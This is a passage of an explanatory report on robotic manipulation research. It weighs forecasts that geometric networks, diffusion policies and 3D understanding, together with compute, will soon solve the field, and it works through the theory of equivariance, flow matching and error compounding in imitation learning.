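# Will geometric deep learning, diffusion models and 3D understanding soon solve physical manipulation, and is compute the limit?

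## The forecast, the objection and how robots learn to handle objects

Robotic manipulation is the handling of objects by machines, including grasping, placing, inserting, folding and using tools. It belongs to embodied AI, the study of AI systems that perceive and act through a body, such as a robot arm, in the physical world or in simulation. Companies and the press often say "physical AI", but *Physical AI* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that the field has no agreed definition of that term. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) points out that most industrial robots still repeat scripted motions or are remotely controlled by a person. Researchers would like robots to learn instead, but they disagree about how soon learning will give a robot something like a person's skill with objects, and about what the obstacles are.

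One forecast rests on three lines of work. Geometric deep learning builds the symmetries of space into a neural network, so that if a cup turns, the planned grasp turns with it. Diffusion models produce an image or a movement by removing noise step by step. 3D scene understanding gives a robot the shapes and positions of things where a camera gives only flat pictures. As an argument, the forecast runs:

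1. Robots have handled objects badly mainly because their networks had the wrong design for the physical world.
2. Geometric networks, diffusion models and 3D understanding supply the right design.
3. Whatever difficulty remains will yield to more training compute, the total arithmetic spent on training a model.
4. Compute is growing fast.
5. So robots will soon handle objects as people do.

The objection has a fork in it:

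1. Handling objects as people do means succeeding with unfamiliar things in unfamiliar places, nearly every time.
2. Either (a) the gains from deep learning are flattening, so further designs and further compute will buy less and less, or (b) robots lack things that designs and compute do not supply, namely data from robots at work, a sense of touch, and reliability.
3. So better designs and more compute will not soon solve manipulation.

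The two branches need different evidence. A robot's lack of touch sensing isn't evidence that deep learning has stalled, and someone who accepts (b) can still expect learning methods to keep improving for decades.

An early text that joins all three methods is Qualcomm's *Embodied AI*, which the engineer Taco Cohen wrote for the chip company's blog in September 2023. Its main subject is the Geometric Algebra Transformer, or GATr. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. GATr puts different sorts of geometric data into one algebraic format, and its layers are equivariant, meaning that when the input rotates or shifts, the output rotates or shifts in the same way. Cohen's team used GATr in a diffusion model that removes noise from a robot's planned path, as an image generator removes it from a picture. Cohen wrote that the method beat all earlier ones at block stacking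 with 1% of the training data. He also expected equivariance to make understanding 3D images and video more efficient.

Qualcomm sells computing platforms for robots, and Cohen recommends them in this article. Block stacking is also a favorable test for a geometric method, since blocks are rigid and the task depends mostly on where they are.

More recent optimism relies more on scale. In a talk in May 2026, Jun Jin (2026) described the field's "prevailing bet" that larger models, larger robot datasets and more compute will broaden what robots can do, following the path that language models took. That bet does not depend on symmetry. In a Chinese report in August, *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), 新浪科技 wrote that physical AI was close to its "GPT-3 moment", a reference to the 2020 language model that persuaded many people to bet on scale. The report opens with a robot that had learned to sweep blocks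 into a bowl with a brush. When researchers swapped the brush for a banana, the robot laid the banana flat across the table and swept with it.

### Two claims in one forecast

According to steps 1 and 2 of the forecast, the design of today's networks is good enough. According to steps 3 and 4, compute is what robots are short of. Either claim can be true without the other.

Eric Jang (2022) accepted the compute claim but gave little weight to the design claim. He compared generative modelling to a pack mule standing on a giant wave, where the wave is compute, the mule is a large standard network, and the load is whichever algorithm one likes, diffusion or one of its rivals. Vincent Sitzmann, whose views appear in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, is hopeful about embodied AI but rejects the 3D premise. He expects world models, which predict what will happen next,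 to skip intermediate steps such as 3D reconstruction. Brown IVL (2026), a vision laboratory at Brown University, takes an intermediate position. Its researchers grant that relying on computation is the most effective path, but still hope that rethinking representations will help with general-purpose dexterity.

Cohen made the design claim without the compute claim. In the Qualcomm article, he named data as the "critical issue", because a robot learns by interacting with a physical environment, and such data is expensive to acquire and not readily available on the internet. That is why he wanted GATr, since a network with rotation built in does not have to learn from examples that a turned cup is still a cup.

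Built-in symmetry helps most when examples are scarce. With plenty of examples and compute, an ordinary network may learn the symmetry by itself, and the special design then matters less. So the best reason for believing the forecast's step 2 (data are scarce) is also a reason to doubt step 3 (compute will do the rest). Both steps can hold if compute can produce data. Peike Li, a researcher who sets out both sides on his blog, calls this the strong version of the optimistic case, in which simulators and video models generate experience and the supply grows with compute. But he says video models are weakest at contact and deformation, where manipulation is hardest. A generated video of a hand closing on a mug, for example, can have correct lighting but a physically wrong grip.

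### What it takes for a limit to bind

Strictly, the bottleneck is the constraint whose relaxation would improve performance most if the others were held fixed. If performance *P* depends on data *D*, compute *C*, network design *N* and hardware *H*, we can compare, say, *P*(2*D*, *C*, *N*, *H*) with *P*(*D*, 2*C*, *N*, *H*). But nobody can double a network design, and doubling a robot dataset may cost far more than doubling a training run, so a fair comparison needs a common unit such as money or time. The bottleneck can also change, and compute may become the bottleneck once data are plentiful.

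*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of whole-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%, so data limited that system's performance. The comparison doesn't show whether more compute would also have helped, because it includes no version with more compute and the same data.

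The test can also rule out a suspected bottleneck. Michael argues in a 2026 essay that new frontier models do not usually lead directly to better robot models, even though many robot models contain a small vision-language model (one trained on images and text). Existing vision-language models already parse commands and identify objects well enough, so they are typically not what limits the robot.

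The usual evidence about compute is less direct, because it is inferred from how laboratories behave. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other domains, and concluded that compute did not seem to be the blocker. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that build far larger models, so they could presumably use more compute for robots if they saw a benefit. They may be wrong about the benefit, or it may appear once they have more data, in which case progress could speed up abruptly.

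Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* presents branch (b) of the objection in full, arguing that even a perfect learning algorithm would still be limited by the robot's hands. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while the Shadow dexterous hand, sold as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can carry 4 kg. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors. One robot hand on the market is advertised as having 17 tactile sensors, and another has 94. Better hands need new materials and motors, and engineers have to build prototypes and wear them out to find out how long they last.

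A reader's comment under the Inference Magazine article gives a good reply, which applies the marginal test by changing the robot's brain and keeping its body fixed. People can steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control after hours of practice, and remotely controlled robots have cleaned messy houses. If a person can do a task through a robot, its hardware is good enough for that task. Operators may be slow or fail at delicate jobs, so this doesn't settle the whole question, but it shows that hardware isn't what keeps robots from doing much ordinary housework. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* also leans towards brains as the bigger bottleneck, while granting that roboticists still argue over dexterity and touch.

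### How a policy is trained and run

The older way to program a robot is to write down the physics and compute motions from it. *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field is moving away from this, largely because it is hard to derive accurate models of how a robot and its surroundings interact. The replacement is a policy, a function trained to turn what the robot senses into its next movements.

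*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes π0.6, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy takes up to four camera images, readings from the robot's joints and a written instruction, and produces a "chunk" of 50 actions, enough for one second of movement. The robot executes perhaps the first 20, then takes a new observation and plans again. During those 0.4 seconds it moves without using new images. This matters little when it is carrying a shirt across a room, but more when a plug has just caught on the rim of its socket. Chunk lengths differ between models; *CogACT2* (November 2026) uses 30 actions by default.

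π0.6 has two parts. A vision-language model takes in the images and words, and an "action expert" starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a chunk of movement, using diffusion. Other policies use flow matching, a close relative. The repeated passes cost time, and the researchers behind *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) try to cut the delay by starting from the robot's most recent actions in place of noise. So one of the forecast's three methods is already standard equipment. Whatever diffusion contributes to manipulation, the success rates of such policies already include it.

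Training starts from demonstrations. Typically a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera video, the joint positions, the actions and a description of the task. Imitation learning then adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded actions when given the recorded observations. The largest source of robot data used to train *CogACT2* contains 946,507 of these recordings, called episodes, which total 2,376 hours and average about nine seconds each.

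A policy can do more with these recordings if it starts from a vision-language model. Policies built this way are called vision-language-action models. The roboticist Ryan Julian, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, gives the example of a robot that has practised picking things up but has never encountered a toy dinosaur or a German flag. It can still put the dinosaur on the flag when asked, because the underlying model was trained on internet data that includes both. That training helps the robot recognise objects, but it has to learn how hard to squeeze them from another source.

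The other way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task, receives a score and adjusts. Julian told ChinaTalk that he and others favoured it until about 2022. Imitation then took over, partly because a robot that is bad at a task learns little from its own attempts, and partly because trial and error in the real world is slow, expensive and dangerous. But the quality and coverage of the demonstrations limit what an imitation policy can do, and human operators give noisy, hesitant demonstrations of very precise tasks.

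Current practice therefore often combines the two. Xu and colleagues first trained π0.6 further on one to ten hours of demonstrations per task. They then froze it and trained a small added network by trial and error to adjust the movements π0.6 proposed. A human supervisor scored each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training discounted this reward by a factor *γ*, less than 1, per time step, so a success at step *T* was worth *γ*<sup>*T*</sup> and the policy gained by succeeding more often or sooner. After practice that produced 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, success on a hard screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%. When plugging in an Ethernet cable, the robot learned to press and wiggle the connector, which no demonstrator had done.

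By the marginal test, practice on the task was a binding limit there, since the pretrained model, the arms and the cameras stayed the same. The added network used camera images and the robot's readings of its own position, but no touch sensor, which is some evidence against the view that precise insertion must wait for better touch sensors. The result doesn't show whether the robot could handle unfamiliar screws.

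### Why handling things is harder than getting around them

Julian told ChinaTalk that a self-driving car has one job, to get from one place to another without touching anything. The physics becomes far more complicated once a robot touches objects, which a general-purpose robot must do to be useful. Rivière and Denain write that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. They add that what a robot learns in simulation carries over to reality more reliably for navigation, which has no contact forces to manage.

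Some tasks can require much tighter tolerances than handling a glass. In Xu and colleagues' screw task, the robot holds an electric screwdriver about 10 cm from its tip and must line the tip up with a screw 3 mm across. At that distance, a tilt of one degree moves the tip by about 1.7 mm, more than half the width of the screw. The robot's view is also poor, because the useful images come mainly from a camera on the other arm's wrist.

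Soft objects add a further difficulty. A towel, a cable or a zip tie changes shape at every touch, so no short list of numbers can describe it the way a position and an orientation fully describe a rigid block. Robots also often cannot undo their mistakes, such as knocking a cup off a table.

### Four measures of "solved"

Rivière and Denain judge robots by reliability, speed, cost and transfer. A forecast that manipulation will be "solved" means little unless it specifies the level required for each.

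Success rate is the obvious measure, but it depends on what counts as a trial. If a job has ten steps and the robot manages each 95% of the time, independently, it finishes the whole job only 60% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 90%. Xu and colleagues tested some tasks from two starting points. The robot succeeded less often from its home position than from just before the hard part, because early errors carried over. The success rate required also depends on the job. Rivière and Denain ask for more than 99% for warehouse picking. For laundry and cleaning at home, they think more than 90% would open a large market, even at a price of around $20,000.

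Speed matters less than it might seem, because a slow robot can work overnight or while its owner is out. Throughput, the number of successful completions in a fixed time, combines speed and success in one figure, so a robot that succeeds only on the fifth try scores lower. Cost has to include the machine and also the people who collect demonstrations for a new task, reset the scene, or step in when the robot gets stuck.

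Transfer means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Rivière and Denain call it the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume a robot can do it unless a test shows that it can. For instance, Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door with a key. The robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had been trained on those particular locks.

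## Theory: what symmetry and diffusion should contribute

According to step 2 of the forecast, geometric networks and diffusion models supply the right design for the physical world. Part of that claim is mathematical, and theorists have worked out how much data a built-in symmetry can save and why diffusion models can handle choices that simpler policies cannot. They have also found errors that neither method removes.

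### Equivariance

In symbols, a function *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*) for every transformation *g* in some group.

A group is a set of transformations that includes the inverse of each one and the result of applying any two in a row. For a robot policy, *x* is the scene, *f*(*x*) is the movement, and *g* is a transformation in the group, such as a quarter turn of the table. A function is invariant if its output stays the same when its input is transformed, so that *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*). The direction of a push is equivariant because it turns with the table, while the force the push needs is invariant.

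The two groups that matter most in manipulation are SO(2), all rotations in the plane of the table, and SE(3), all rigid motions in space, meaning any rotation combined with any shift. Designers often use only a finite subgroup of SO(2), such as *C*<sub>8</sub>, the eight rotations by multiples of 45°.

Suppose a puck sits at the centre of a table, with a target mark 20 cm to its east, and a person demonstrates the 20 cm push. An ordinary network trained on that one recording won't necessarily push north-east when the mark lies north-east. A network with *C*<sub>8</sub> symmetry built in will, because turning the scene by 45° turns its output by 45°, giving a push of 14.1 cm east and 14.1 cm north. The same holds for the other six directions, so one demonstration covers all eight.

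Eight is the maximum. If the task is to press down on the puck with no target mark, all eight rotated scenes are identical, so the extra copies add nothing. If the mark is at 22.5°, between two of the built-in directions, the network still has to interpolate.

One way to build in a symmetry is to average over it. *Morphological Symmetries of Deformable Objects* (2026) gives the formula for a policy *π* and a group *G* with |*G*| members:

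*π̄*(*s*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *g*·*π*(*g*<sup>−1</sup>·*s*).

In the puck example, the program turns the scene *s* back by each of the eight angles, runs the network on each version, turns the eight proposed movements forward and takes their mean. The result is equivariant for any *π*, because turning the scene only reorders the terms of the sum. This takes eight runs of the network for each decision. Other designs, such as GATr, constrain the network's layers instead.

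### How much data a symmetry saves

Until 2021, theorists could show only that symmetry improved the worst-case guarantees for a network. That left open the possibility that ordinary training finds the symmetry by itself. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved a gain that is strictly above zero, for the simplest case. Their model is linear, its inputs follow a normal distribution, and the true function is itself linear and equivariant, with some noise of variance *σ*² in the recorded outputs. With *d* inputs, *k* outputs and *n* examples (*n* larger than *d* + 1), enforcing the symmetry lowers the expected test error by

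*σ*²(*dk* − *m*)/(*n* − *d* − 1),

where *dk* counts the free coefficients of an unrestricted linear model and *m* counts those that remain once the model has to respect the symmetry.

For the push, the input is the position of the mark and the output is the displacement, so *d* = *k* = 2. A linear map between them has four free coefficients, and rotational symmetry leaves two (how much to stretch and how far to turn). The gain is therefore 2*σ*²/(*n* − 3), which is 0.2*σ*² with 13 demonstrations and 0.02*σ*² with 103. So in this very simple model, built-in symmetry helps most when examples are scarce.

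Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, covered a much wider class of functions. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, and neural networks behave like it in certain regimes. The error then shrinks in proportion to

(*σ*² vol(*M*/*G*)/*n*)<sup>*s*/(*s* + *d*/2)</sup>.

Here *M* is the space of possible inputs, and *M*/*G* is the same space with inputs that differ only by a symmetry counted as one. *d* is now the dimension of *M*/*G*, and *s* measures how smooth the true function is. If *G* is finite, the volume of *M*/*G* is the volume of *M* divided by the number of elements in *G*, so with *C*<sub>8</sub> each example counts as eight.

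A continuous group can help more because it can also lower the dimension *d* in the exponent. Suppose the inputs have six dimensions and *s* = 4. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 56 times as much data. If the function is invariant under all rotations in space, which form a three-dimensional group, *d* can fall to three, and the same cut takes about 24 times as much data. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can beat this rate in the worst case.

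The full factor of |*G*| may need a large dataset. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), which treats a related setting, the multiplier approaches the size of the group only as examples accumulate. This is compatible with the shrinking gain in Elesedy and Zaidi's formula, because the multiplier is how many examples each recording is worth, while the formula describes how much error is left to remove. With ten thousand good demonstrations of a push, the error is already tiny, so there is little left to remove even if each demonstration counts as eight.

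Robots meet these conditions only loosely. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem covers invariant functions, such as one that predicts whether a grasp will hold, but a policy has to output the grasp itself. The theorem also requires a compact group, roughly one without unlimited shifts, so it covers rotations but not all of SE(3). For a large transformer trained on camera images, the factor of eight indicates the rough size of the effect but isn't guaranteed.

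### Where the symmetry fails

A rigid object keeps its shape under any motion in SE(3), the group of 3D rotations and translations, but gravity means that some of those rotations change the task. If someone turns a full mug about its vertical axis, the right grasp turns with it, whereas tipping the mug on its side spills the coffee. The policy in *Hierarchical Equivariant Policy via Frame Transfer* (2025) is therefore equivariant to translations in all three dimensions but to rotations only about the vertical axis.

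Folding a T-shirt loses a symmetry for the same reason. *Morphological Symmetries of Deformable Objects* explains that a plain shirt with identical front and back has four symmetries on its own: leaving it as it is, mirroring left and right, swapping its two faces, and mirroring and swapping together. When the shirt lies on a table, gravity and the table's surface rule out swapping the faces, so only the first two remain. Symmetry could therefore expand the researchers' 12 demonstrations to at most 24, rather than 48.

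The robot's body can break a symmetry that the scene has. If the table and the planned push are both rotated by a quarter turn, the new push may require an elbow to bend past its limit. It may also bring the arm near a singularity, a posture from which it cannot move its hand in some direction. *Where Does the Symmetry Break?* (2026), which studies inserting parts into tilted holes, points out that if engineers set the arm's stiffness joint by joint, the stiffness at the tool depends on the arm's posture, so the same commanded motion can press differently on a tilted hole. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) reports that collisions and contact with the floor also break symmetry, and tests a way to relax the symmetry constraint while still somewhat reducing the data needed for training.

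Cameras add a complication, because a symmetry of the scene need not be a symmetry of the image the network receives. If a table turns, its image from directly above turns too, but a camera looking from the side records a new image that no rotation of the old one can produce. *Pix2Act* (2026) uses a symmetry of the cameras instead. Its network marks points in each camera's image, and the system triangulates them into a 3D movement. If a camera rolls about its line of sight, the marks rotate with the image, and the triangulation cancels that rotation.

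In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculated how much error a mismatch causes. An imposed symmetry is correct for a scene if the transformed scene also occurs in the data and requires the transformed action. It is incorrect if the transformed scene occurs but requires a different action. It is extrinsic if the transformed scene never occurs. For example, a network may be symmetric under rotations of a photograph taken at a slant, even though no camera in that position could have taken the rotated images.

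Building an incorrect symmetry into a network can impose a minimum error. An invariant classifier must give the same answer for all inputs related by the symmetry, so at best it gives their most common correct answer and gets the rest wrong. Wang and colleagues assume the network can represent any function that respects the symmetry, so neither a bigger network nor more data reduces this minimum. For example, a network that treats all quarter turns alike cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, which limits its accuracy on the ten digits to 90%. In their test on printed digits, it scored 92.5%, slightly above the limit, probably because a turned 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts.

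The same bound was tested on a simulated robot with two jobs. In one, it had to stack a triangle on a cube, and mirroring the scene also mirrored the correct movement. In the other, it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, even when the scene was mirrored. If a share *c* of the episodes is stacking, a mirror-symmetric policy can succeed in at most 0.5 + 0.5*c* of all episodes, or 80% when 60% are stacking. The symmetric policy's measured success rates were close to this limit, while an ordinary convolutional network did about equally well on every mixture.

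The effect of extrinsic symmetry is harder to predict. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reports that it may help a network learn, which could benefit robots with slanted cameras. Wang and colleagues built a case where it hurts performance by giving the two sides of the sorting table different shades of grey, so that a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. The mirror-symmetric policy could now tell left from right, but only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

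So a designer has to know which symmetries a task has. This is feasible for a robot that sorts parts on a flat table, but much harder for a general-purpose household robot, because the same person may ask it to "put the red one on the left" and then to "stack these", and those tasks have different symmetries.

### Diffusion and flow matching

An ordinary regression policy outputs one movement for each scene. A diffusion policy outputs a sample from a distribution of movements.

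To train one, a program takes a demonstrated chunk of actions, *A*<sup>0</sup>, and mixes it with random noise *ε* from a normal distribution. For an arm with seven joints, a chunk of 50 actions is a list of 350 numbers. At noise level *k*, the mixture is

*A*<sup>*k*</sup> = *α*<sub>*k*</sub>*A*<sup>0</sup> + *β*<sub>*k*</sub>*ε*.

At level 0, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0, so the chunk is clean. As *k* rises to its maximum *K*, *α* falls to 0 and *β* rises to 1, leaving pure noise. (*Flow Matching in the Low-Noise Regime* (2025) writes the same equation with a continuous noise level.) The network *ε*<sub>*θ*</sub> receives the noisy chunk, the noise level and the robot's observation *O*. Its job, as *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) describes it, is to estimate the noise that the program added. The training loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over demonstrations, noise levels and noise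 samples:

*L*(*θ*) = E‖*ε* − *ε*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*O*, *A*<sup>*k*</sup>, *k*)‖².

When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to start from. The program draws pure noise *A*<sup>*K*</sup> and applies a rule, given in *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024), that in slightly changed notation reads

*A*<sup>*k*−1</sup> = *c*(*A*<sup>*k*</sup> − *γε*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*O*, *A*<sup>*k*</sup>, *k*) + *z*).

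Each pass subtracts a fraction *γ* of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise *z* and rescales by *c*. After *K* passes, the list of numbers is a chunk of actions the robot can execute.

Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be a noise sample, *x*<sub>1</sub> a demonstrated action and *t* a number between 0 and 1, with *t* = 1 now at the clean end. The loss, in the form that *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) uses, is

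*L*(*θ*) = E‖*v*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*t* *x*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *t*)*x*<sub>0</sub>, *t*) − (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)‖².

The network thus learns which way to move from any point on the line between noise and action. A robot policy also feeds the observation into *v*<sub>*θ*</sub>. To produce an action, the program starts from noise and follows the velocity in small steps. Under some technical conditions the two methods are equivalent.

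### The obstacle on the path

Suppose a box stands between a gripper and its goal. Half the demonstrators passed 10 cm to the left of the box (−10) and half passed 10 cm to the right (+10). A least-squares policy outputs the single number *a* that minimises

½(*a* + 10)² + ½(*a* − 10)² = *a*² + 100.

The minimum is at *a* = 0, so the gripper hits the box. More demonstrations of the same kind would only confirm the zero.

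Diffusion and flow matching also minimise squared errors, so it may seem odd that they escape this. They do so because they average something else. As *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) explains, flow matching aims at the mean velocity among all the lines that pass through a given noisy point. For the box, with 10 cm as the unit of length, one can work this velocity out exactly:

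*v*(*x*, *t*) = [tanh(*tx*/(1 − *t*)²) − *x*]/(1 − *t*).

The tanh term is the average destination for a sample now at *x*. At *t* = 0 it is zero, because pure noise carries no information about the destination, and every sample drifts towards the middle. By *t* = 0.5, a sample at *x* = 0.2 has an average destination of 0.38, so it moves right. A sample at −0.2 moves left by the same amount. Each sample ends at +10 cm if it starts on the right and at −10 cm if it starts on the left, so the initial random draw determines the side.

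If the program makes only one pass, a single step from *t* = 0, every sample lands at exactly zero and the gripper hits the box, as with least squares. With two passes, a sample that starts at 1 ends 7.6 cm to the right. If the box blocks everything within 5 cm of the centre line, the gripper still hits it about 42% of the time. The repeated passes slow a diffusion policy down, but they also separate left from right, so designers who cut passes to save time need another way to keep the two apart.

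The box example also shows how symmetry and regression can conflict. Suppose the box and the goal are straight ahead, and the policy is deterministic with mirror symmetry built in. The scene is its own mirror image, so the policy's path has to be too, and the only such path runs straight into the box. The policy will hit the box even though the symmetry is correct, and even if every demonstrator went left. A mirror-symmetric diffusion policy avoids the collision by going left half the time and right half the time, because only its distribution over paths has to be symmetric.

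It is less clear how often real tasks present such ties. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, lists handling several valid ways to act among the method's advantages. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions whether diffusion-like policies learn more than one way to act on popular benchmarks, including some that researchers had proposed because they seemed to require it. If one operator records all the demonstrations and always passes on the left, least squares has no conflicting actions to average and works fine.

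### Small errors compound

Imitation learning trains a policy on situations that the demonstrators reached. Once deployed, the policy reaches situations through its own actions. If the gripper drifts 5 mm off course, the camera shows a view that may not appear in any demonstration. The next action is then likely to be worse, and the drift grows.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let a task have *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a situation the expert reaches. Then the policy's total cost *J*(*π*) and the expert's total cost *J*(*π*\*) satisfy

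*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*.

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and can spoil every later step. With one mistake per thousand decisions, the extra cost can reach 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. The extra cost does grow this fast in some problems, so the bound is tight.

In most tasks it is easier to recover from a mistake, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method, DAgger, that takes advantage of this. DAgger lets the partly trained policy act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds those answers to the dataset and trains again. The extra penalty is then about *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over right afterwards, and *ε* is now measured on situations that the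 policies themselves reached. If a mistake adds at most 5, the extra penalty over 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.5. If a mistake cannot be repaired, like dropping an egg, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the penalty again grows with *T*². DAgger also needs an expert who can label thousands of situations after the fact, and labelling a robot arm's actions this way is tedious.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that even plain imitation can avoid a shortfall in reward, relative to the expert, that grows with the square of the number of steps *T*. The policy must use the same network at every step, the network must be able to represent the expert, and training must minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall then grows only in proportion to *T*, and it does not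 grow with *T* at all if the total reward has a fixed range.

This is good news for language models, which choose from a finite list of words. The argument is harder to apply to robots, whose actions are real numbers. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that results of this kind depend on matching the expert exactly with high probability. A learner can get ever closer to the right joint angle, but its chance of matching it exactly stays at zero. They also prove how badly a learner can do when it sees only demonstrations and does not know the dynamics, meaning how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action.

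| Dynamics and demonstrations | Policies covered | Error at work relative to error on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances die out, with or without the expert in control | Smooth, one action at a time, with any randomness independent of the situation | Can grow as 1.05<sup>*T*</sup>, up to a ceiling |
| Disturbances die out only while the expert is in control | All policies, given enough dimensions | Can grow as 2<sup>*T*</sup>, up to a ceiling |
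| Disturbances die out while the expert is in control, and the demonstrations spread widely around each path | Smooth and deterministic | Grows at most roughly in proportion to *T* |

As a one-dimensional example, let *x* be the gripper's sideways drift, and suppose that each step multiplies it by either +1.1 or −1.1, depending on a property of the system that the learner does not know. The expert never drifts, so the demonstrations do not reveal the sign. Near zero, any smooth policy amounts to adding a correction *kx*. To shrink the drift, *k* must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 in the +1.1 system, and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the −1.1 system. These ranges do not overlap, so the drift grows exponentially in at least one of the two systems.

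The systems in the first row of the table are subtler. They would settle down if left alone, but trying to copy the expert destabilizes them. In simulations of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random commands worked better than every learned policy. Ordinary imitation also got worse at the task as training went on, even while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so that error was a misleading measure of progress.

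Over 100 steps, 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> is about 131. If the error on demonstrations falls with the square root of their number, offsetting that factor takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. But the growth rate of 1.05 comes from a system built to be difficult, and no one has measured the rate on a robot arm. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, and found no dependence on task length. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for simple policies, but it doesn't show that errors grow this fast on a typical task.

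### Remedies and their conditions

The results in the table may not apply to policies that violate their conditions. The first row does not cover policies that execute actions in chunks, because they do not choose one action at a time. It also does not cover diffusion policies, because their randomness depends on the situation, although Simchowitz and colleagues proved a weaker penalty for a broad class of smooth random policies. In their simulations, diffusion did better than regression, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. The expert in those simulations had only one way to act, so diffusion may help robots for a reason unrelated to the choice between left and right.

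In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on error for robots that execute actions in chunks. If disturbances die out by themselves and the robot executes sufficiently long chunks without using new observations, its error when performing the task is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. A robot that predicts chunks but replans after every action loses this guarantee and falls under the first row. Many arms have a low-level controller that drives the hand to each commanded position, which Zhang and colleagues argue makes disturbances die out in the required sense.

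For systems where disturbances grow, they recommend changing the data. While the expert demonstrates, a program adds small random errors to the executed actions but records the expert's intended actions. The recordings then show how to recover from small errors. Some demonstrations have to stay free of added noise, because the noise shifts the path and a policy trained only on noisy recordings learns that shift. Unlike DAgger, this takes a single round of data collection. But the proof assumes smooth dynamics, and contact forces change abruptly. The force on a plug 1 mm from a socket's rim jumps from zero to a large value when the plug touches the rim.

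Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on the explanation for chunking. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into 12 simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. States in which errors clearly shrank were rare. Among the states where he could tell which happened, growth was common, and replanning seldom reversed it. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers another mechanism. The later actions in a chunk rest on an older observation, made when the robot had drifted less and the scene still resembled the demonstrations. This may well be why chunking works. If so, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not explain its success on those tasks, and designers can't rely on the guarantee for new ones.

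The most direct remedy is to drop the assumption that the learner sees only demonstrations. Xu and colleagues let their robot practise inserting screws and scored its attempts, so it learned from the results of its own errors and none of these lower bounds applied. This approach requires more robot time rather than more computing.

### From data saved to dates

Theory can establish a saving in data under stated assumptions, but the theorems do not include the numbers needed to turn that saving into a date. If a laboratory's robot data doubled every year, an eightfold saving from building in *C*<sub>8</sub> would be worth three doublings, so the laboratory could have enough demonstrations up to three years sooner. This assumes that rotation accounts for most of the variety it would otherwise have to record. That might be true for pushing pucks, but cups also differ in shape, weight and slipperiness,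 and a network that handles every rotation still has to learn about those from examples. The theorems also give only the ratio between two dataset sizes, so they are equally consistent with household manipulation needing ten thousand hours of demonstrations or ten billion.

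## Controlled experiments on network design and training method

To measure what one part of a design contributes, researchers train two policies on the same demonstrations, changing only that part, and count how often each finishes the task. The theorems don't provide these success rates. In practice the policies usually differ in other parts too, and the size of a reported gain can depend heavily on those other differences.

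### Symmetry with few demonstrations

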